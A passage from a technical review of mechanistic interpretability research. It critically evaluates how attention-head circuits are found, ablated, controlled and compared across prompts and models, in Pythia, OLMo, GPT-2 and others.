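| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 | +2.1 / −1.2 / −2.1 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 | +36.4 / −50.6 / −50.9 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 | +2.0 / −9.9 / −52.5 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 | −5.6 / −0.2 / −3.0 | Fail |

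The first community consisted of five of the 16 heads in OLMo's first layer. Removing the whole layer raised the loss by 1.78, and removing only these five heads raised it slightly more. Xu concludes that the five account for essentially all of the layer's contribution to this task. Another possibility is that the other 11 hurt performance when the five are missing, like the heads outside the IOI circuit.

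The Pythia community on synthetic prompts was much less compact. Its 25 heads were spread over seven layers and had a mixture of attention patterns. Removing random sets of 25 heads from the same layers did more than half as much damage as removing the community.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes its input through specialised subnetworks. Clustering on all the natural-text prompts found almost no match with the attention labels, so Xu divided the prompts by routing. The match that stood out from random divisions came from a group of 637 prompts. But removing that group's best community of heads lowered the loss on those prompts, meaning the predictions improved by this measure. The loss fell even more (by 1.25) on the other 1,363 prompts. If these heads formed a circuit specific to the first group, removing them should have done the most damage there. A cluster can therefore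 reflect a real statistical pattern without being a circuit.

### Why the metrics disagreed

The loss depends on how the target logit compares with all the other logits:

$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{target}} ,$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. If every logit falls by 3, the target logit falls by 3 but the loss and the predictions stay exactly the same.

Something close to this happened in Pythia on natural text. The target logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term of the formula must have fallen by 2.95. Xu suggests that later layers partly reconstructed the missing output. A simpler explanation is that the removal lowered most logits by a similar amount. If so, the $z$-score of −52.5 mainly measures a shift that doesn't affect the predictions. The heads still mattered, but the rise in loss and the fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% are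 better evidence of that than the $z$-score.

The same formula explains the mixed result in OLMoE. On the group of 637 prompts, the target logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage by the study's own criterion, although Xu describes it as a change in the wrong direction. Accuracy barely changed, but the loss improved because the competing logits fell further. The model may have become less confident, which would lower the average loss if it had often been confidently wrong.

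These two cases suggest that the target logit should not be the main indicator, although Xu recommends using it that way. Subtracting a competitor's logit from the target logit, as in the IOI metric, would remove the shift they share.

### How strong the evidence is

The largest $z$-scores came from the tests with the weakest controls. In the two synthetic tests, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the community, and the $z$-scores were around 2. In the natural-text tests, the random heads could come from anywhere in the model. OLMo's community had ten heads in the first two layers, whereas a random set of ten would have only about one there. Every later layer can use these early heads' output, so removing many of them might be unusually harmful however they were grouped. The $z$-scores of 36 to 51 therefore don't show that the clustering found the right heads within those layers.

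Five controls are also too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so a reported $z$-score of 2 could be anything from 0.7 to 3.3. Even if the candidate does more damage than all five controls, its rank-based p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. For Pythia's synthetic test, only 31 other heads were available in the seven layers, so any two control sets of 25 shared at least 19 heads.

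In separate work on induction circuits, Xu shows that a single random set of heads can be misleading. Removing one random set from Pythia 1B raised the model's score on an induction task from 4.05% to 36.05%. With eight new random sets, the score averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%.

OLMo's baseline accuracy on the synthetic task was only 1%, or 20 correct answers out of 2,000. Removing the five heads reduced the number of correct answers to 5. The model could hardly do the task even with those heads, so this test provides little evidence about how it performs induction.

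The selection wasn't fully unsupervised either. The attention labels helped determine the number of clusters and which candidate was chosen. But only one of the nine heads in Pythia's natural-text community had a label, and only two of the 22 in OLMoE's did, so the labels described little of the clusters they helped select. The stated size range for Pythia was 4 to 12 heads, but one of its communities had 25. Xu also used the same prompts to find the clusters and to test them, so the tests can't show whether the communities matter on new text.

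The study still supports its main conclusion that clustering can only propose a circuit. The OLMoE result clearly shows that a statistically reliable cluster need not be a circuit. The evidence that clustering identifies circuits in the other two models is weaker than the number of passes suggests.

### Attention patterns and function during training

To test whether heads become important when their attention pattern appears, Xu also took heads that belonged to a class in the finished model, such as first-token heads, and removed them at earlier stages of training.

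| Model and training so far | Heads | Selectivity for their usual target | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, 2 billion tokens | First-token | 0.6 | Accuracy falls ($z=-6.1$) |
| Pythia 1B, 1 billion tokens | Previous-token | 74 | Loss improves ($z=-5.4$) |
| OLMoE, 419 billion tokens | First-token | 30 | Accuracy falls ($z=-6.1$) |
| OLMoE, 838 billion tokens | First-token | 187 | Accuracy falls ($z=-5.8$) |

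In OLMo, removing the heads that would later become first-token heads did damage even when they paid no special attention to the first token. In Pythia, removing the previous-token heads did no damage at a stage when they had a clear attention pattern and varied outputs, with an effective rank of 32. In OLMoE, attention to the first token became six times as selective, but the effect of removing the heads hardly changed.

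A strong attention pattern is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to matter. But the metrics measure next-token prediction in general, not the specific function that the label implies. OLMo's heads may have been useful in some other way before they became first-token heads, so the result doesn't show that their eventual function came before the pattern.

### What a better test needs

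A good control is a random set of heads with the same number in each layer as the group being tested, and there should be enough controls to estimate how much their effects vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Controls can also show that a ranking is wrong. In a model of gene activity in single cells, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that removing 20 random heads slightly reduced performance, while removing the heads that best matched known gene regulation did not.

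The test should use different prompts from those used to choose the heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, went further and used a different kind of prompt. They first gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the symbols A, B and C, varied the number of Bs, and searched for small sets of heads that carried the resulting change in the model's preference between two answer words. A set scored well if zeroing it removed the change and patching it with average outputs from the other condition reproduced the change in both directions.

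In the final test, which used natural language, the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and judged which state had more support. It answered 77.2% of the questions correctly. Removing eight heads selected only on symbolic yes-or-no prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets matched by layer. Removing heads selected on natural-language prompts, with different items and wording from the test, lowered it by 15.2 points. The symbolic heads therefore had a partial effect on the new task. They might help weigh the evidence or only help write "yes" or "no", and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

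Random sets also don't control for the search that produced the candidate. A search through hundreds of heads can find a damaging set by luck. For one arrangement of the symbols, Li, Khargonekar and Shen therefore repeated the entire selection 99 times with shuffled condition labels. None of the shuffled results matched the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 repetitions.

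A test also needs several metrics and a check on unrelated abilities. Gong and colleagues added different sets of heads to an incomplete IOI circuit and measured how closely its response to losing the name movers matched the full model's. The heads with the largest effects after the name movers' removal gave the closest match. But removing those heads together with the name movers also changed the predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.09 for the documented backups, so they were important heads in general rather than specific backups. There is a similar concern about the induction community that Wang found from GPT-2 small's weights, because removing it also increased the loss on ordinary text.

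### Published circuits as an answer key

Researchers often check a new method by comparing its groups with the roles in a published circuit, usually IOI. This saves them from testing every group by intervention, but they have to assume that the published roles are correct.

Some published labels for attention heads are doubtful. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined six published circuit analyses. One labels head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. In another circuit, which tracks objects in boxes, several heads didn't consistently behave as their labels implied.

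The IOI labels have similar problems. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, all documented backups, had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Removing the name movers raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup, and changed head 11.2 from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. A method that ranks all eight heads highly will match the published labels, but some of those heads may not be backups in the usual sense.

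Another difficulty is that an AI system doing the analysis may already know the published answer. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on each component, described its role and grouped components with similar roles. Its results often came close to the published ones. But when the researchers asked the underlying model about the IOI circuit without giving it data, it listed most of the heads and their functions from memory. The agent didn't rely on memory alone, because its performance dropped sharply when the researchers added enough noise to the experimental results. Still, matching a well-known paper's results is poor evidence that a system can analyse a new circuit.

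One proposed alternative is to test whether heads in the same group are interchangeable. This test swaps the QK matrices of two heads, measures how much the model's predictions change, and then does the same for the OV matrices. The average change is the distance between the two heads, and these distances are then used to calculate a silhouette score for each grouping.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
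|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups were better than random ones in all five circuits, so they reflect something about how the heads work. But none was well separated, and the agent's best run scored higher in three circuits. Some of that advantage is luck, since that run is the best of 15 groupings.

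The swap test could make dormant backup heads seem interchangeable with irrelevant ones, because swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes little. It also tests for a different kind of group than removal does. A previous-token head and an induction head can't replace each other, but together they form a circuit. A clustering method that groups them would have correctly found heads that work together, but its output wouldn't match an answer key based on roles.

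## Whether the same heads are found on different prompts

Head scores and clusters depend on the prompts used to compute them. In Xu's closure study, for example, clustering produced a candidate community of 25 heads in Pythia 1B on synthetic prompts and one of nine heads on natural text. If modest changes to the prompts give a very different list of heads, the list reflects the dataset as much as the model.

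### Comparing two lists of heads

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between head $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of heads. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. As the comparison of patching methods on Llama-3.1-70B showed, it can be low just because many unimportant heads have swapped places.

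Two other measures consider only the top of the ranking. Suppose two sets of prompts each give a list of the top five heads, and three heads are on both lists. The top-five overlap is 3/5, or 60%. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared heads by the number on either list:

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} = \frac{3}{5+5-3} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43 .$$

Two lists of five heads that share three have a Jaccard index of 0.43, which is far more overlap than expected by chance. Two random lists of five from GPT-2 small's 144 heads would share 5 × 5/144, or about 0.17 of a head, on average, and would share three or more about once in 5,000 tries. Longer lists overlap more by chance. If each list contains a random 30% of the heads, the index will be about 0.18.

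Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result depends on the particular prompts in a dataset. From 500 prompts, they draw 500 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute every head's score. After repeating this many times, they take the middle 95% of a head's scores as its interval. They can also count how often the head ranks in the top five. However, the bootstrap only resamples prompts already in the dataset, so if all 500 use the same sentence template, it can't show how the scores would change with a different one.

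### What an average hides

Suppose head A scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while head B scores 0.5 on every prompt. Their averages are equal, so they tie in the ranking. With 100 prompts, head A's bootstrap interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which shows that the average is fairly precise but not that the head scores 0 on half the prompts. To see that, the researcher has to look at the scores for individual prompts.

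*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the components selected on different prompts, using six tasks and five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the 10% of heads and MLPs with the highest scores. They then formed a consensus set of the components selected on at least half the prompts, and measured the share of each prompt's selection that belonged to this set. The median share was 88.6% with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, and 78.4% with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. Random selections would have produced no consensus set.

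This is good evidence that mostly the same components matter from prompt to prompt, but many of them are MLPs. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG consensus sets, so we can learn almost nothing about heads from the high consistency there.

A component can also recur because the model needs it for everything. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own consensus set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets for other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the sets for all six tasks, but only three were heads, and one of those was an attention sink. To show that a head is specific to a behaviour, researchers therefore need to check that it doesn't recur on unrelated prompts.

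Changing the scoring method changed the selected heads more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP head sets for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG sets of two different tasks.

### Resampled and reworded prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the whole search on different data. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement. Their circuits consist of connections between components, so their measurements don't apply directly to lists of heads.

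| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model gave different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled by bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts reworded | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 20 connections each share about 14 of them if their index is 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of this size would share about 18 connections.

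Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because a new dataset should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The datasets may have differed in size. The rewording average also leaves out the verb task. This table therefore doesn't show that wording matters less than sampling.

The researchers also calculated exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean, so approximation error adds to the real variation. Averaging removes much of this noise. For example, if the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. The circuits probably still change because many connections score so close to the cut-off that a small difference decides whether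 they are included. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that circuits may have a stable core and a changing periphery.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one version of Llama-3.2-1B, two circuits for greater-than had 10 and 28 connections but shared only three, an index of 0.086. One search took the median score over prompts and patched in activations from corrupted prompts, while the other summed the scores and patched in average activations. Both circuits gave the same output as the full model on about 80% of prompts, so neither was clearly better by this measure. On IOI the index fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits gave a different output from the model on most prompts, so their instability is less surprising.

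*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording the instructions had little effect on the circuits that five larger models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, use to grade text. Repeating the circuit search with paraphrased instructions produced circuits that overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap.

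Changing the answer format changed the heads much more. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, Feldhus and colleagues analysed 17 heads from the circuits for two formats. Nine were only in the circuit for ratings from 1 to 5, five were only in the one for a categorical answer, and three were in both. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since "4" and "Yes" are different outputs and need different behaviour metrics.

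### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

An early test of a known circuit on new prompts changed the IOI example by adding the words "Mary was happy" just before John gives away the drink. According to the standard account, the IOI circuit finds the repeated name and suppresses it. Here both names are repeated, so the circuit should fail. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that it did *better* than the full model:

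| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did well because of how the researchers isolated it. The duplicate-token and induction heads belong to the circuit only at the second "John", so the test replaced their outputs at other positions with averages. This removed the signal that "Mary" was also repeated. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attended mostly to "John", which is always the wrong answer, and this helped the name movers output "Mary".

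Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found all the original heads again. The overlap in connections with the original circuit was 92% on prompts with two mentions of "Mary" and 85% on prompts with three. The list of heads therefore generalised well, even though the explanation of what the heads do was incomplete.

Even on the original prompts, the circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers calculate it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the original 87% for the IOI circuit changes with several choices:

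- Removing the connections outside the circuit, instead of the heads outside it, gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when the researchers also distinguished between token positions.
- Replacing outputs with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ignoring token positions, so that a head had to be inside or outside the circuit everywhere, also lowered the scores.

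Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero.

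Rai and colleagues have since tested more variations on larger models. They wrote versions of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, and located a circuit for each version separately. They then tested each circuit on the other versions' prompts in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a circuit as failing on another version if it was less faithful than that version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

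| Task | Both circuits worked on the other version | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs. Some failures may be small, since any shortfall greater than the noise counts as a failure, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An IOI circuit found on one kind of sentence therefore can't be assumed to work on other kinds, although Nainani and colleagues' results show that it sometimes transfers well.

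### How the corrupted prompt changes the question

Activation patching detects only information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", different replacements test for different things:

| Replacement | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Output on a prompt where the second "John" is "Mary" | Information about *which* name is repeated |
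| Output on a prompt with three different names | Information that a name is repeated, as well as which one |
| Output after adding noise to the name's token vector | Any information from that token, depending on the strength of the noise |
| Zero | Everything the head writes, including what is the same on every prompt |

A duplicate-token head that only signalled that some name is repeated would therefore score about zero with the first replacement but could score highly with the second. Both scores would be correct, so two studies can report different scores for the same head simply because they used different corrupted prompts.

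Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the correct circuit is known. The transformer calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. Zeroing that connection breaks the calculation, but replacing its value with that from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

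The circuits found also change with the strength of the corruption. Méloux and colleagues added noise to GPT-2 small's token vectors at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5, and the circuits' overlap varied most at around 0.2. Since no strength is obviously correct, they recommend reporting results for a range of strengths.

### A head that recurs on related questions

Some heads seem to recur where expected. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They identified features for spatial relations, each represented by a direction in the residual stream, and used attribution patching to find the heads that influence each feature. In the corrupted run, they replaced the vectors for the image with an average over many images. A high score therefore means that a head carries information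 from the specific image, whether or not that information is spatial.

Head 13.1 had one of the highest scores for several questions about whether one object was "on top of" another, and it attended to the relevant parts of the image. It didn't show this attention pattern on unrelated questions. The lowest-scoring heads didn't attend specifically to the relevant regions, even on the spatial questions. The top heads were also largely the same whether Batra and colleagues took the gradient on the clean run or the corrupted one.

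This is the right kind of comparison because it includes questions where the head should *not* be active. But the evidence for this head is a few attention maps, without overlap statistics for many questions. The researchers also didn't remove the head to see whether the model's answers about "on top of" would change.

### Stable attention patterns and unstable roles

Attention patterns can be highly stable. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) described each of BERT-large's 384 heads by 21 numbers, which record how much attention the head gives to tokens at different distances, to the current token, and to punctuation and special markers. They then used k-means to divide the heads into four groups. When they repeated the clustering ten times with half the data, about 96% of the heads stayed in the same group every time. The figure was similar, at least 94.4%, for versions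 of BERT trained on three further tasks.

It isn't clear whether the test split the prompts or the heads in half. If it split the heads, it shows that the boundaries between the groups of heads are stable, but not that each head behaves the same way on different text.

Either way, the groups differed greatly in importance. The researchers removed each one in turn and tested the model on questions about a passage:

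| Group removed | Approximate number of heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9% |
| Attend broadly | 100 | 79.9% |
| Attend to nearby tokens | 100 | 4.6% |
| Attend both broadly and to special tokens | 131 | 73.3% |
| Attend mainly to special tokens | 51 | 81.4% |

The second and third rows are the most informative because the groups are about the same size, yet removing one barely affected the model while removing the other destroyed its performance. A head can attend to the same kind of token on every prompt without contributing anything that later layers need. Its contribution can also change while its attention stays the same. The vector it writes depends on what it reads, and that vector's effect depends on what the other heads have written.

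Some heads also have different attention patterns on different inputs. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, recorded every head of three code-writing models on 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks, and clustered each head's patterns separately. Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model had only a few types of pattern, but many in the 7-billion-parameter model had a wide variety, especially in later layers. Katzy and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict from the patterns whether the model's answer would be correct. The most informative heads differed from task to task, but the classifiers were right only 55% to 70% of the time, so they are a weak guide to which heads matter.

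### Finding a circuit for each prompt

If a model uses different mechanisms on different prompts, researchers can find a circuit for each prompt and then group the prompts. But scores from a single prompt are noisy. *Query Circuits* (2025) includes a baseline that averages the scores over a prompt and nine paraphrases.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. The method starts from a head that directly affects the answer. To find why that head attends where it does, the method splits the output of each earlier component into the directions that the head's QK matrix reads, then removes the most influential pieces until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become connections in the circuit, and the process repeats for the heads that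 wrote them.

The researchers compared the circuits for different IOI prompts by the Jaccard index of their connections, counting two connections as the same only if they also used the same direction, and then clustered the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the prompts formed two clear groups, depending on whether the right name came before or after the wrong one. The 15 different wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the prompts formed many smaller groups, which followed the wording.

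The name mover 9.9 was in the circuits for both of GPT-2 small's prompt groups, but the signals it received pointed in partly opposite directions. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that the researchers' automated system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, that signal couldn't identify it, and 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of the heads in each circuit would not show this difference. The descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of GPT-2 small's signals passed a statistical test of whether the description fitted.

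Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The circuits often shared components, but many of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

Rai and colleagues' method, which clusters prompts by their attribution scores, worked best when the mechanisms differed sharply. In seven pairs of task versions, neither version's circuit had worked on the other version. The clustering mostly separated the versions in these pairs, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly worked on different versions. Random groups of prompts produced such a split in two of the seven. For pairs where at least one circuit had transferred, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers had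 also set the number of clusters to the number of versions, which they wouldn't know for a new dataset.

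## Whether the same heads are found in different models

A head's number has no meaning outside its own model. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their matrices, leaves the function the model computes unchanged. So if two models start from different random weights, head 9.6 in one has no more in common with head 9.6 in the other than with any other head in that layer. Layer numbers are slightly more comparable between models, because every model applies its layers in order.

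Heads in the same positions are worth looking for only in models with a common ancestor, such as a model and its fine-tuned version. Separately trained models can still have heads with the same roles, and can share an overall organisation, for example by using one set of heads for two related tasks.

### Six copies of one small model

Xu trained six copies of the 51-million-parameter model that recalls a code word, each with a different random seed. All six learned the task. In each copy, Xu picked out the heads whose outputs became much more varied during learning. The model has eight layers of 16 heads, numbered from zero.

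| Seed | Heads picked out |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| 256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

A few head numbers, such as 7.13, recur across copies, but only by coincidence, since the numbering is arbitrary. The difference in layers is more meaningful, because one copy's heads are all in the first layer and the other five copies' heads are all in the last three layers.

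Xu then removed the heads found in one copy from another. These are the accuracies for seeds 42 and 271:

| Heads removed | Seed 42, step 4,000 | Seed 271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.526 |
| Those found with seed 42 | 0.151 | 0.251 |
| Those found with seed 271 | 0.838 | 0.273 |
| Random heads from the last two layers | 0.844 | 0.518 |

In the last column, the heads found with seed 42 did slightly more damage to the seed-271 copy than that copy's own heads did. This contradicts Xu's summary of the tests on all six copies, which says that one copy's heads have no effect in another. Xu concludes elsewhere that both copies use the same four first-layer heads, but those four are effectively an arbitrary choice in the seed-271 copy. Removing any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage there, and the random heads came only from the last two layers, so they can't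 rule this out.

The score may also have missed important heads. With seed 271, it rose by only 9 to 11 for the chosen heads, compared with 20 or more with seed 42, and it may have risen by up to 11 for some first-layer heads too.

The four heads found with seed 42 put 14% to 27% of their attention on the code word, while no other first-layer head put more than about 6% there. Xu gives these measurements only for that copy of the model, so the other copies may use the same mechanism in different places or a different mechanism.

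### Matching heads by their attention

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, avoid the numbering problem by matching heads between copies. They trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 copies of each model that had two, four or eight layers and five copies of each 12-layer model. For each head $h$ in one copy, they searched the same layer of every other copy for the head with the most similar attention:

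$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{h'}\;\text{sim}(h,h'_n) .$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $h'_n$ is a candidate head in copy $n$, and sim is the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention weights, averaged over a set of prompts. If a head's best matches in two other copies have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, its stability is 0.7.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that also shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable and hardly changed the models' perplexity.

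The stability score uses the best match among 8 to 16 candidates, so even unrelated heads will have some similarity, and a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. Two heads that both attend to the first token will also match, whatever else they do. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so the values for short prompts probably overstate the agreement. The score also doesn't measure what the heads write.

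Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they measured its similarity differently, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. They also found that less stable heads tended to matter more for prediction in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy.

### Induction heads in larger models

Xu's method for finding a circuit has three steps:

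1. Rank all heads by how varied their outputs are, summed over training.
2. Select heads with the attention pattern that the task should need.
3. Remove the selected heads together, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers and from removing every head in those layers.

The first step contributed little in larger models. In Pythia 410M, only three of the 11 induction heads ranked in the top 30. Xu therefore relied on the second step for the three larger models below.

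| Model | Induction heads | Accuracy | Without them | Without random heads | Without previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.4, 7.0, 7.1 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% | 0.00% |
| OLMo 1B | 2.11, 4.12, 12.8 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% | 0.00% |
| OLMoE | 5.10, 7.0, 9.8, 12.14 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% | 0.30% |

There is good evidence that the same roles recur in different models. Each model has a few induction heads, and induction also fails without its eight or nine previous-token heads, as the standard two-head mechanism predicts. The heads' positions vary widely, from the third layer to the thirteenth.

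The evidence is weaker for OLMoE because removing one set of random heads also eliminated most of the ability. All three models were poor at the task even before any heads were removed, since it uses random tokens. But on ordinary text, at positions where induction would help, removing OLMoE's four heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

The number of heads depends on the threshold. Xu required a selectivity of 50, a value chosen on Pythia 410M, and then tried other thresholds on each larger model:

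- In OLMo, two heads with a selectivity above 100 accounted for almost the whole effect.
- In OLMoE, any threshold from 30 to 50 gave the same four heads.
- In Pythia 1B, accuracy reached zero only when Xu lowered the threshold to 10, which added eight heads.

Xu argues that induction circuits stay small as models grow, with 11 heads in Pythia 410M and three in Pythia 1B. But if the circuit includes every head needed to bring accuracy to zero, the circuit has 11 heads in both models. That would be a larger share of the heads in Pythia 1B, which has only 128 in total, compared with 384 in Pythia 410M.

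### The claim that 17% to 19% of heads are specialised

Xu also claims that 17% to 19% of a model's heads do identifiable specialised work, regardless of the model's size. This range comes from the 30 highest-ranked heads in each of two 144-head models and the 80 highest-ranked in Pythia 410M. In these three groups, 28, 27 and 65 heads respectively had one of six recognised attention patterns, or 19.4%, 18.8% and 16.9% of all the heads in each model.

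But the top 30 of 144 heads and the top 80 of 384 are both 20.8% of the total, so no result could have been higher than that. The counts show that most heads in the top-ranked fifth had a recognised pattern. Heads outside that fifth can have one too. In the 124-million-parameter model, about 29 heads attended mainly to the first token, and none was in the top 30. Including them raises the share of that model's heads with a recognised pattern to about 40%.

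Xu's later check counted heads that attended to the induction target more than to 99% of randomly chosen positions. The share was 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, but 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu therefore limited the claim to models of the same family and similar size. Even for those models, the agreement may be a coincidence, because the check counts heads with one pattern, while the original figure counts heads with any of six.

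### The IOI roles in three models

Induction is a simple behaviour with a well-understood mechanism. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested whether the roles in the IOI circuit also recur across models. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and removed each group. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90.4% intact) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE (58.6%) |
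|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five with the name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five with the S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

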